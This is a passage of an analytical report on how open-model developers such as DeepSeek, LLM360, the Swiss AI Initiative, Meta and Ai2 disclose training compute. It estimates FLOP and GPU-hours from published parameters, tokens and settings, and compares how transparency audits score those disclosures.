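The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre operates. Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200s, modules that combine a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70B model, 7% more than the first formula gives, probably because the figure includes attention. The paper also reports around 6 million GPU-hours and an estimated 5 GWh of electricity. The run took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.

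Hernández-Cano and colleagues state that 6 million GPU-hours is an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime, loading weights and a slow start. They measured 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, which is close to the 6 million figure.

Other figures in the paper suggest how large the omission is. The team estimates that training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, once the system was working properly. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47% more than the published number. The higher total lowers implied utilisation from 32% to 21%, based on a peak speed equal to the H100's.

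The energy estimate is based on the longer period. At the 560 watts per module that the team assumed, 8.8 million hours would use 5 GWh, while 6 million would use only 3.4 GWh. Dividing the published 5 GWh by the published 6 million hours gives 830 watts per module, well above the 660-watt limit at which the centre ran them. The paper contains enough information to resolve the discrepancy, but a database that copied only the two headline numbers would list figures for two different amounts of machine time.

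### K2 and K2-V2

LLM360 released its first K2, a 65-billion-parameter model also called K2 Diamond, to show how developers train large models. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LLM360 K2* that developers often keep such details private for business reasons. The team published 140 checkpoints, the training logs and the training data in the exact order the model saw it. They also reported that they used 480 A100s hosted in NVIDIA's cloud.

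K2's developers expressed its training FLOP only as a ratio, about 35% fewer than Llama 2 70B. Unlike most such ratios, this one can be converted to a total, because Meta published Llama 2 70B's size and token count. K2's first training stage used 1.4 trillion tokens, which implies 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 65% of Llama 2 70B's total. K2 then trained on another 69.3 billion tokens to handle longer inputs, which brings its total to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 32% fewer than Llama 2 70B. The published ratio therefore evidently covers only the first stage.

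At 40% utilisation, 480 A100s would need about 111 days for that much work. LLM360 also kept four spare servers ready to replace broken ones. The 480 excludes their 32 GPUs, which would add 7% to the total.

The project disclosed less about the hardware for its next model, although that model took about eleven times as much compute. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes servers with eight H200s each, down to the speed of the network cards, but does not give the number of servers. It does give the token counts. Pre-training on 12.25 trillion tokens took 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the first formula, and four further stages on 2.7 trillion tokens added 1.1 × 10^24. Counting only the pre-training tokens would miss 18% of the total compute.

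K2-V2 and Apertus 70B therefore took almost the same amount of compute and are both fully open, but only the Apertus team published GPU-hours.

### What code and logs allow a reader to reconstruct

The missing chip count for K2-V2 can be worked out from the training settings. At each step of pre-training, the model learned from 1,200 text sequences. The K2 Team split these among identical copies of the model, three sequences to a copy, and spread each copy over eight GPUs:

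1,200 ÷ 3 = 400 copies

400 × 8 = 3,200 GPUs

The method works for the first K2, whose GPU count is known. LLM360 ran 15 copies on 32 GPUs each, which gives the stated 480. The K2 Team also says it raised the number of sequences from the 1,136 its calculations recommended to 1,200 because of hardware constraints, as one would expect if the sequences had to be divided evenly among a fixed number of chips.

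With 3,200 H200s at 40% utilisation, pre-training would have taken about 47 days, or 3.6 million GPU-hours. This is probably too low because, according to the settings, the team saved memory by discarding each layer's intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. The chips in effect ran the forward pass twice, performing about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. That brings the pre-training total to roughly 6.9 × 10^24 operations, a third more than the formula counts. Utilisation is usually calculated without the repeated work, so it tends to be lower for a run like this one.

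Readers can use training logs instead of guessing how long a run took. Logs normally record the time of each step, so a reader can add up the hours and multiply by the number of chips to get chip-hours. Ai2 publishes logs for Olmo 3, and LLM360 publishes them for K2. If a run stopped and restarted, the reader would have to join its logs and decide whether to count the gaps.

Logs and checkpoints can also show work that the developer discarded. When K2-V2's training became unstable, the system returned to an earlier checkpoint and tried again. The K2 Team later reconstructed the "clean" run that led to the final model and compared it with the abandoned branches. Token counts include only the clean run. Someone with the complete logs could add the compute used on the abandoned branches, which the Frontier Model Forum would leave out.

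Full documentation also makes it possible to estimate the compute used to generate synthetic data. The K2 Team says it used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to generate about 950 billion words of questions and answers for pre-training. Alibaba does not name the exact model it used for Qwen3. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, generating the K2 text took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if the model also processed as much input text as it generated, the total was less than 1% of K2-V2's pre-training compute.

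Research compute is much harder to estimate because outsiders can only work it out if the developer publishes its experiments. The K2 Team describes a few, including a comparison of ways to lower the learning rate, which used a 257-million-parameter model trained on 41.5 billion tokens and took only 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP per run. It also mentions an early attempt to extend the model's context length that made results worse, but doesn't give enough detail to estimate the compute used.

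### Public funding, research aims and the sale of chips

A public computing centre has its own reasons to report how its machines are used. Engineers from the Swiss centre that runs Alps contributed to the Apertus paper, which describes the training as the largest job yet run on the machine and as proof that it can handle such work. The GPU-hours and the chart of training speed support that claim. Taxpayers funded both Alps and the computer used to train BLOOM, and neither project had a product whose costs it needed to hide from competitors.

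Compute figures make Ai2's results look better. OLMo 2 does not lead every comparison on test scores, but it does well for the amount of compute it used. Ettinger and colleagues stress that Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3-32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. A developer that trains a good model with little compute gains from publishing the figure. Naming suppliers can also be a way to thank them, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledge the support of Google and Cirrascale.

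However, projects with a research mission do not always publish a compute figure. LLM360 has the most explicit commitment to openness of these projects, but it published the least about the hardware it used for K2-V2. The K2 Team does not explain why it left out the chip count. The omission may have been an oversight, since readers can work out the number from the settings in the paper.

Ettinger and colleagues class IBM's Granite 3.3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano as open-weight rather than fully open. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), IBM supplied its own report on Granite 3.3 for the December 2025 edition of an index of developers' transparency. CRFM's researchers had to compile the reports on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral themselves. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and those that must account for the AI they use probably value such documentation.

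NVIDIA was not among the 13 companies in that edition. It makes most of its money from chips, so a competitor that copies its training methods may well become a customer. This gives NVIDIA a reason to share what other companies protect, and reporting a large chip count also advertises its product. NVIDIA has released some of its training data, and the K2 Team used one of the Nemotron post-training datasets for K2-V2.

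NVIDIA's own engineers reported the 20% average utilisation on some of its large clusters in a paper about a tool for finding and fixing wasted capacity. They published it even though low utilisation shows a chip seller's customers how much of the advertised speed they may not get.

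## 2026: DeepSeek-V4 and the current practice of each developer

DeepSeek published GPU-hours for V2, V3 and R1, but only a ratio for V3.2. In April 2026 it released two V4 models and published neither GPU-hours nor a ratio. Outsiders must now estimate DeepSeek's training compute from parameter and token counts, as they do for Alibaba's Qwen models.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) is the technical report for both models. In it, DeepSeek gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for each, but no accelerator-hours, training cost or chip count. It doesn't name the chips it trained on either, though commentators at ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), concluded that they were NVIDIA's. The first formula gives these estimates for pre-training:

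V4-Pro: 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, and V4-Flash took about a quarter less. DeepSeek was already planning to increase pre-training compute when it released V3.2.

Readers can check the parameter counts against the layer sizes in the report. Each expert in V4-Pro has three 7,168 by 3,072 matrices, which total 66 million weights. The model has 61 layers with 385 experts each, and each token uses seven experts per layer. The experts therefore hold 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters and 28 billion of its 49 billion active ones. Attention layers and the vocabulary tables hold most of the rest.

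Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the token counts this way. The abstract gives "more than 32T" tokens for both models, and the report gives each model's count later. Using 32 trillion for V4-Pro would lower the estimate by 3%.

Estimates of V4-Pro's GPU-hours are much less certain. If its training performed as many operations per GPU-hour as V3's, it would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, which would cost $15.7 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used for V3. At the lower efficiency of DeepSeek-V2, it would have taken about 13 million hours. Both estimates assume H800s and would change with a different chip.

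DeepSeek clearly timed its training closely, since it reports that one new component, a more elaborate set of connections between layers, added 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage. It also reports that V4-Pro processed at most 94.4 million tokens per training step, which implies at least 350,000 steps. But it does not say how long a step took or how many chips it used. Readers can calculate the chip count for K2-V2 but not for V4, because DeepSeek describes its methods of dividing V4 among chips without giving the numbers.

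The FLOP figures DeepSeek publishes for V4 are for running the model, not training it. With an input of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2. V4-Pro took almost three times as much pre-training compute as V3 and V3.2's additional pre-training combined, so the 27% should not be read as a ratio of training compute. In its FLOP figures for running V4, DeepSeek also counts an operation on shorter numbers as a fraction of one, whereas calculations of training compute normally count every operation once, whatever the number format.

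### What the V4 estimates leave out

The formula misses several kinds of work. The published layer sizes are detailed enough to estimate some of them for V4-Pro:

| Work outside the formula | What DeepSeek publishes about it | Rough addition to V4-Pro's total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Layer sizes and a range of sequence lengths | 6% at 4,000 tokens, 12% at 64,000 |
| A module that predicts one token further ahead | Its depth, one layer | 4% |
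| The optimiser, which calculates each update to the weights | Ten rounds of matrix multiplication per update | Under 1% |
| Work lost to unstable training | That it happened | Unknown |
| Post-training | The stages and "more than ten" teacher models | Unknown |

Attention is the largest of the three that can be estimated. DeepSeek began training on sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and one million, but it doesn't say how many tokens it used at each length. The percentages in the table assume that documents fill the whole sequence, so they are too high for short documents. They also leave out the small network that selects which earlier text each token attends to. Even so, attention could be enough to put V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law.

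DeepSeek had trouble keeping training stable for both models. The loss, a measure of prediction error, sometimes jumped, and the system then returned to an earlier checkpoint. The jumps kept recurring, so the engineers also temporarily changed how the model chose experts after each one. Training took about 20% longer in that mode. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible but doesn't say how often this happened or how many steps it discarded. The 33 trillion tokens presumably exclude tokens from the discarded steps.

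DeepSeek may have lost more compute earlier, in a failed training run in mid-2025. The Chinese outlet 36Kr, citing unnamed insiders, reported "a relatively serious case of training failure" at the company, in ChinaTalk's translation. According to ChinaTalk, this probably delayed V4 by months. If the failed run was an earlier attempt at V4, its compute is missing from both estimates. It would count as research compute, and DeepSeek has published nothing from which to estimate it.

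The most important omission is post-training compute. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It also trained different specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it distilled the specialists into a single model, using answers that the single model had written. Post-training compute therefore includes training every specialist, generating the single model's answers and running the specialists on them.

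DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training compute exceeded 10% of its pre-training compute, but it published no such ratio for V4. If the ratio for V4-Pro were 10%, post-training would add 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP to the model's total, more than a quarter of V3's pre-training compute. The actual ratio could be much higher, since DeepSeek replaced part of V3.2's post-training procedure with distillation from specialist models.

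The models also changed after April. DeepSeek called the V4 release a preview, and its release list dates the general release of V4-Pro to 13 August. By September, DeepSeek's reported scores for V4-Pro had risen from 90.1% to 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 38.3% to 65.3% on Apex, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The base model's scores, measured before post-training, were the same in both reports on most of the tests they share. Differences in test conditions may explain some of the gain, but DeepSeek probably did more post-training over the summer. An estimate based on the April report would leave out any such training too.

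### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, withdrew V4-Pro. DeepSeek's announcement linked to the weights and a technical report (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 45 trillion training tokens, but its main text again omits the accelerator-hours, cost, chip type and chip count for training.

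The active parameter count needs some interpretation, because DeepSeek gives two. The model has 40 layers in two halves. When it reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the first half, which uses 8 billion parameters. When it writes, each token passes through both halves and uses 16 billion. In pre-training, the model has to predict every token, so every token should need both halves. That makes 16 billion the right number for the formula:

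6 × 16 × 10^9 × 45 × 10^12 = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using 8 billion would halve the estimate. DeepSeek also writes that the model matches V4-Pro's base model with a quarter of the active parameters, but the quarter figure is correct only for the average of 8 billion and 16 billion. An outsider who used a quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion would underestimate the training compute by about 25%.

The comparison with V4-Pro shows why parameter counts are a poor substitute for training compute. V4.1-Flash has about a third of V4-Pro's active parameters by the count that applies in training, but DeepSeek trained it on 36% more tokens. Its pre-training therefore took 45% as much compute as V4-Pro's:

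| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP (first formula) | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | April | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 times |
| V4-Pro | April | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 times |
| V4.1-Flash | September | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 times |

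That is still a large saving if the two base models are equally good. DeepSeek's own results support this for code and general knowledge but not for rare facts. V4.1-Flash scored 42.3% on a test of short factual questions, against 55.2% for V4-Pro.

The lookup tables in the last row store information about short sequences of tokens. The model retrieves only a few entries for each token, so the tables add many parameters but little computation. Including all 196 billion parameters in the formula would make the estimate 13 times too high.

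DeepSeek gives more detail about sequence lengths than it did for V4. It trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens from the start and switched to one million after 34 trillion tokens. In 38 of the 40 layers, each token attends to up to 512 selected entries and a window of 128 recent tokens. An outsider can therefore estimate the attention that the formula leaves out. For one token in the forward pass:

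Attention: 640 entries × 64 heads × 512 dimensions × 4 FLOP × 38 layers = 3.2 × 10^9 FLOP

Parameters: 2 × 16 × 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP

Attention adds about 10%, bringing the total to roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Selecting the 512 entries takes further computation, which grows with the length of the text and would matter most in the last 11 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports no instability this time, so an estimate based on the token count should be closer to the computation the chips actually performed.

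To let V4.1-Flash accept images, DeepSeek first trained a separate vision model on about 47 billion image-text pairs. The vision model's published dimensions imply roughly 400 million parameters, and it divides each of those images into at most 256 patches. This training would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the main model's pre-training. In a second stage, DeepSeek connected the vision model to a 4-billion-parameter language model, trained them on another 236 billion tokens and then discarded the language model. That work contributed to the released weights, but a count of V4.1-Flash's own parameters and tokens leaves it out.

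### Post-training V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek attributes most of the improvement in V4.1-Flash's post-training to more data and more reinforcement learning. Its charts show scores on programming tests rising with the number of training steps. The compute per step varies, because the model may write a short answer or work on a task for hours. The charts therefore show that more compute helped, but not how much DeepSeek used.

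The method also makes it harder to say which runs produced the model. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning several times with different software tools, merged the resulting checkpoints and started new runs from the merged model. For the final distillation it used more than 40 teachers, some from earlier stages of development. The Frontier Model Forum's argument for leaving out discarded branches would not apply to these teachers, because they shaped the final model. But the European Commission's exclusion of teacher models could remove much of V4.1-Flash's post-training compute from a declared total.

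A FLOP estimate or a count of accelerator-hours would leave out some of the machines used in training. To practise tasks such as repairing software, the model worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that DeepSeek runs on ordinary processors outside its GPU pool. V4.1's training needed millions of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek reports that one machine can hold more than 2,500 lightweight sandboxes before it slows down, so a million would need at most 400 machines. An outsider can therefore estimate the size of this hardware better than that of DeepSeek's GPU cluster.

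DeepSeek released new weights on 17 October. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of software for running language models, describes them as a minor update. The September report covers the original weights, so its figures would leave out any compute used for the update.

DeepSeek is much more open about the hardware it uses to run the model. On 2 December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cui (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* ("DeepSeek goes open source again: what has it achieved this time?"), reported that the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens per second, measured with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens. If DeepSeek also named the chip it used for training and published the measured training speed, outsiders could calculate the training hours.

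### The latest figures from each developer

Only DeepSeek's model in the table below is from 2026. The other rows show 2025 releases and leave out anything those developers have published since. Some of these releases may no longer be their developers' newest, since by October 2026 *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) was describing a comeback by Western open models. The FLOP column uses the first formula except for gpt-oss-120b, where the estimate is based on GPU-hours.

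| Developer | Model | FLOP | Accelerator-hours | Chips | Tokens | Active parameters | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 4.3 × 10^24 | Not found | Not found | 45 trillion | 16 billion | Indirect |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Unknown | Not found | 3,000 H200s | Not found | 41 billion | Partial |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (September 2025) | 2.7 × 10^23 | Ratios to two earlier models | Not found | 15 trillion | 3 billion | Indirect, partial |
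| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 2.2–3.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | H100s, number not found | "Trillions" | 5.1 billion | Direct |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | H100s, number not found | 40 trillion | 17 billion | Direct |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 2.3 × 10^24 | Not found | 6,144 TPUv5p | 14 trillion | 27 billion | Indirect, partial |

None of the six developers stated a FLOP total for these models, and only Meta gave both accelerator-hours and a token count. Outsiders can estimate training compute for every model except Mistral's.

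The table doesn't include two leading Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. DeepSeek compares V4.1-Flash with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both open models, but only in size and test scores. It describes V4.1-Flash as significantly smaller than either. The size difference doesn't establish which of the three took the least training compute, because a smaller model can take more than its size suggests, as the comparison with V4-Pro showed.

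The developers have moved in different directions since 2023:

- Meta published GPU-hours for every main generation from Llama 1 to Llama 4, but with much less supporting detail after Llama 3.1 405B.
- Google's practice hardly changed between the first Gemma and Gemma 3.
- Alibaba gave token counts for Qwen, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but no GPU-hours for their pre-training, and in 2025 it added some ratios between models.
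- Mistral published no compute figures for its first models, then emissions for Mistral Large 2 and a chip count for Mistral Large 3.
- OpenAI withheld the training compute of GPT-4, a closed model, in 2023 but gave GPU-hours for gpt-oss in 2025.
- DeepSeek went from direct disclosure for V2, V3 and R1 to indirect disclosure for V4 and V4.1.

DeepSeek has changed its compute reporting the most. In 2024 it reported compute in the same way as Meta, but by 2026 it was reporting less than Alibaba had for Qwen3-Next. It gives no reason for the change in either report. The 2026 report still describes the architecture, training schedule and software at length, as the 2024 report did.

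In December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk-management framework that restricts the release of its most capable models' weights under some conditions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, outsiders could not check its parameter count, the only part of the current training-compute estimates that they can verify themselves.

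## What audits of disclosure have measured

Three studies have measured how often developers disclose training compute or the hardware used for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 26% for compute. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no indication of which chips were used to train more than 40% of the most popular models on Hugging Face. In October 2026, Islam and Zaman reported that none of 27 open-weight releases met their criterion for a compute total. Outsiders can still estimate the training compute of most of those 27, so the results depend heavily on what each study counted as disclosure.

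### The criteria

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities that covers foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Nine concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the total including research, the duration, the hardware, the hardware's owner, the allocation within the company, energy, carbon emissions and water. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average, so a score partly reflects the effort a company put into the process.

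Islam and Zaman applied 24 of these indicators, four of them on compute, to 41 releases from 17 model families. They considered only pre-training and worked mainly from technical reports available by 29 August 2026. ChatGPT did a first round of scoring, and both authors then checked every score. The second author reviewed existing records rather than scoring from scratch, so they could not calculate a rate of agreement.

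| Criterion | What the developer must publish | Open-weight releases that passed | Fully open releases that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | An amount, usually in FLOP, and how the developer measured or estimated it | 0 of 27 | 2 of 14 |
| Duration | Both elapsed time and accelerator-hours | 1 of 27 | 1 of 14 |
| Hardware | Number and type of chips | 9 of 27 | 10 of 14 |
| Provider | Who supplied the machines | 6 of 27 | 11 of 14 |

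Only OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from the chip maker Cerebras, met the criterion for total compute. Llama 1 and BLOOM met the criterion for duration.

### Compute scores by company

IBM and Writer, which sell AI mainly to businesses, each earned all nine compute points in the Index. DeepSeek came third with four, followed by Meta and AI21 Labs with two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned one each, and Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none.

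Even the companies that earned a single compute point disclosed little about their compute. Wan and colleagues report that nine companies named their compute provider, and exactly nine earned any compute points. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI must therefore have earned their only point for naming the owner of the machines, which was often the company itself.

The five companies with open-weight flagships earned 40% of the available compute points, and the eight with closed flagships earned 17%. IBM accounts for much of the first figure and Writer for much of the second. Without them, the shares fall to 25% and 5%, and the remaining companies with closed flagships earned all their points for naming the provider.

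The scores cover only one flagship model per company. According to Stanford CRFM, Google's was Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's was o3 and Mistral's was Mistral Medium 3, none of which is open-weight. OpenAI's score of zero therefore leaves out the GPU-hours it published for gpt-oss, and Google's single point leaves out the chip counts it gives for Gemma.

IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose training settings, $2 million (a fifth of the total) for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret this as about 80% for the final run. Because these shares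 differ so much, a company's total spending can't be reliably estimated from the cost of its final run.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score across all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall.

In 2023, the Index team gathered public information on 10 companies. In 2024, it asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. The reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, and several companies disclosed their FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. Some developers evidently had compute figures they were willing to publish when asked.

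Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. NVIDIA was among those that declined. The Stanford team prepared reports itself for six companies.

The test also changed, with only 9 of the 100 indicators staying the same, 55 new ones, and several of the others made stricter. It covered DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time. Leaving out those four raises the 2025 average to about 49, which removes about half of the fall. Some of the remaining fall is probably real, since Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but the averages cannot show how much.

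In 2024, AI21 reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh of energy. The company's *AI21 Receives a Top Score on Stanford University Transparency Index* listed "compute and hardware specifications" among the areas in which it had excelled. In 2025, AI21 reported neither compute nor energy. Wan and colleagues call this a direct regression, but Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) covers Jurassic-2, while the 2025 edition of the index scored Jamba-1.6. AI21 therefore stopped reporting compute for its flagship model rather than withdrawing a figure it had already published.

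Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same criteria to every release. They made 24 comparisons between successive releases in ten families and found that developers gained compute points six times and lost them ten times:

| Criterion | Gained by | Lost by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
| Duration | None | Llama 2 |
| Hardware | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3 | Llama 2, Falcon-H1, DeepSeek-V3.2, K2-V2 |
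| Provider | Llama 2, Qwen3 | Falcon 2, Gemma 3, Olmo 3, K2-V2 |

These counts exaggerate the decline in useful information about compute. Four of the ten losses concern the provider, information that does not help estimate FLOP. Without that criterion, there were four gains and six losses.

Olmo 3 lost the point for a compute total because Ai2 gave a total for OLMo 2 but not for Olmo 3. But the OLMo 2 total was only parameters multiplied by tokens, whereas for Olmo 3 Ai2 gave the chips and time for each stage, from which a reader can learn more about what the machines did. The loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 is more serious because DeepSeek replaced a chip count and GPU-hours with a ratio. Islam and Zaman warn that a lost point does not mean a developer withdrew information or changed what it did.

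### How published figures fail the test

Meta stated that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Islam and Zaman acknowledged this figure and the GPU-hours, but gave the release no point for total compute because Meta had not explained how it measured or estimated the total.

The requirement is somewhat useful because a stated method would show whether the total includes attention, which would change it by about 9%. But the first formula reproduces Meta's figure to within 1%, so the method is not hard to guess. OLMo 2's total, calculated with the same formula, passed because Ai2 explained the calculation. Meta's total is easier to check because Meta also published training speeds and GPU-hours.

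Stanford CRFM's Index scorers were just as strict with Llama 4. Meta's model card gives a combined 7.38 million H100-hours for Scout and Maverick. The scorers gave no point for compute because the figure was not in FLOP, none for duration because Meta did not give the elapsed time, and none for hardware because Meta did not give the number of chips.

Meta received a point for reporting emissions of 1,999 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but not for the GPU-hours. It almost certainly calculated the emissions from those hours, because the rate per GPU-hour is the same for both models. Meta also received no point for energy because it reported power in watts, although multiplying its 700 watts per GPU by the published hours gives about 5.2 GWh.

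The scores for Apertus are harder to understand. Its developers published a FLOP total, GPU-hours, an estimated duration and the range of GPUs they used, but Apertus failed on the FLOP total, duration and hardware. Llama 1 passed on duration with a similar combination of days and GPU-hours. Islam and Zaman explain six scoring decisions in detail, but none is about Apertus. They acknowledge that they may have missed or misinterpreted evidence.

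### Scoring the same releases by direct disclosure

Under a looser test, any direct disclosure of training compute counts, whether in FLOP or chip time. The table shows the results for 25 of the 41 releases, covering the main families. The last column shows whether outsiders can estimate pre-training compute from active parameters and tokens.

| Releases | Passed the strict test for a compute total | Direct disclosure | Can be estimated from parameters and tokens |
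|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 2 and 3.1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Falcon (7B, 40B and 180B, scored together) | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2, V3, V3.2 and V4-Flash | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Ministral 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Open-weight total** | **0 of 18** | **6 of 18** | **15 of 18** |
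| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Apertus, BLOOM and Pythia | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| K2 and K2-V2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Fully open total** | **1 of 7** | **5 of 7** | **7 of 7** |

Every open-weight developer gets the same result on the strict test. The looser test separates Meta, the Technology Innovation Institute and DeepSeek up to V3 from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. It also shows that DeepSeek changed its practice after V3. The strict compute total doesn't show this change because all four DeepSeek releases score zero on it.

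The last column can be extended to the whole sample because Islam and Zaman also scored whether developers published the size of their training data. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met this criterion, and the three Mistral releases and Gemma 3 did not. Google did publish token counts for Gemma 3, but the model probably failed because the criterion requires separate figures for text and images. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate pre-training compute for 24 of the 27 releases, including Gemma 3. Some of these estimates may be too low, because the size of a dataset does not show how many times a developer trained on it.

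Researchers routinely make such estimates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored zero on all four compute criteria, and DeepSeek published the same kinds of figures for the larger V4-Pro. Epoch AI still estimates V4-Pro's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the result of the first formula, and labels the estimate "likely", its middle confidence level.

The looser tests show that developers publish more than the strict scores suggest, but an estimate of training compute based on token counts still leaves out post-training and discarded work.

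### Why DeepSeek's two scores differ

DeepSeek earned four of nine compute points in the Index, but Islam and Zaman gave DeepSeek-V3 only one of four. The scores differ partly because the Index covered R1 and all its training stages, while Islam and Zaman covered only the pre-training of V3's base model. To cover all the stages, the Index's scorers combined the V3 report with the supplementary material that DeepSeek published in *Nature*.

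Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* shows how the Index scorers awarded each point:

| Criterion | Index, for R1 | Islam and Zaman, for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total | No | No |
| Hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | Yes | No |
| Provider | Yes | No |
| Allocation within the company | Yes | Not scored |

The Index scorers calculated duration from DeepSeek's rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which gave about 55 days for V3's pre-training. They added 12 days for R1-Zero and R1, making 67 in total. V3's report contains everything needed to calculate the 55-day figure, so the difference in scope does not explain why V3 failed on duration. Islam and Zaman presumably did not accept a duration that the scorer had to work out.

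To identify the provider, the Index scorers concluded from the phrase "our cluster" in the V3 report that DeepSeek owned the machines. Islam and Zaman gave V3 no point for the same phrase.

The point for allocation looks generous. The indicator covers how a company divides compute among its teams, but the scorers accepted DeepSeek's GPU-hours for each training stage. They were stricter about the compute total. They noted that a reader could estimate FLOP from the GPU-hours but gave no point because DeepSeek had not stated the result, even though they did the arithmetic for DeepSeek on duration.

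Neither score is a good measure of how much an outsider can learn about DeepSeek's training compute. V3's table of GPU-hours was one of the most useful disclosures of its time, but it added nothing to the compute total in either study.

### Models missing from the sample

Llama 4, gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron models are missing from the 41 releases. Islam and Zaman normally required a technical report or paper by the developer, and Meta did not publish one for Llama 4. They also excluded post-trained models unless the documentation described a separate base model, which probably rules out gpt-oss. They give no specific reason for leaving out NVIDIA, but they describe the sample as selected and do not claim it is complete.

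Adding Llama 4 and gpt-oss would not have raised the number of disclosures under the strict test, because neither Meta nor OpenAI gave a FLOP total for them. Both count as direct disclosure under the looser test, and including each as one release would raise the open-weight share from 6 of 18 to 8 of 20.

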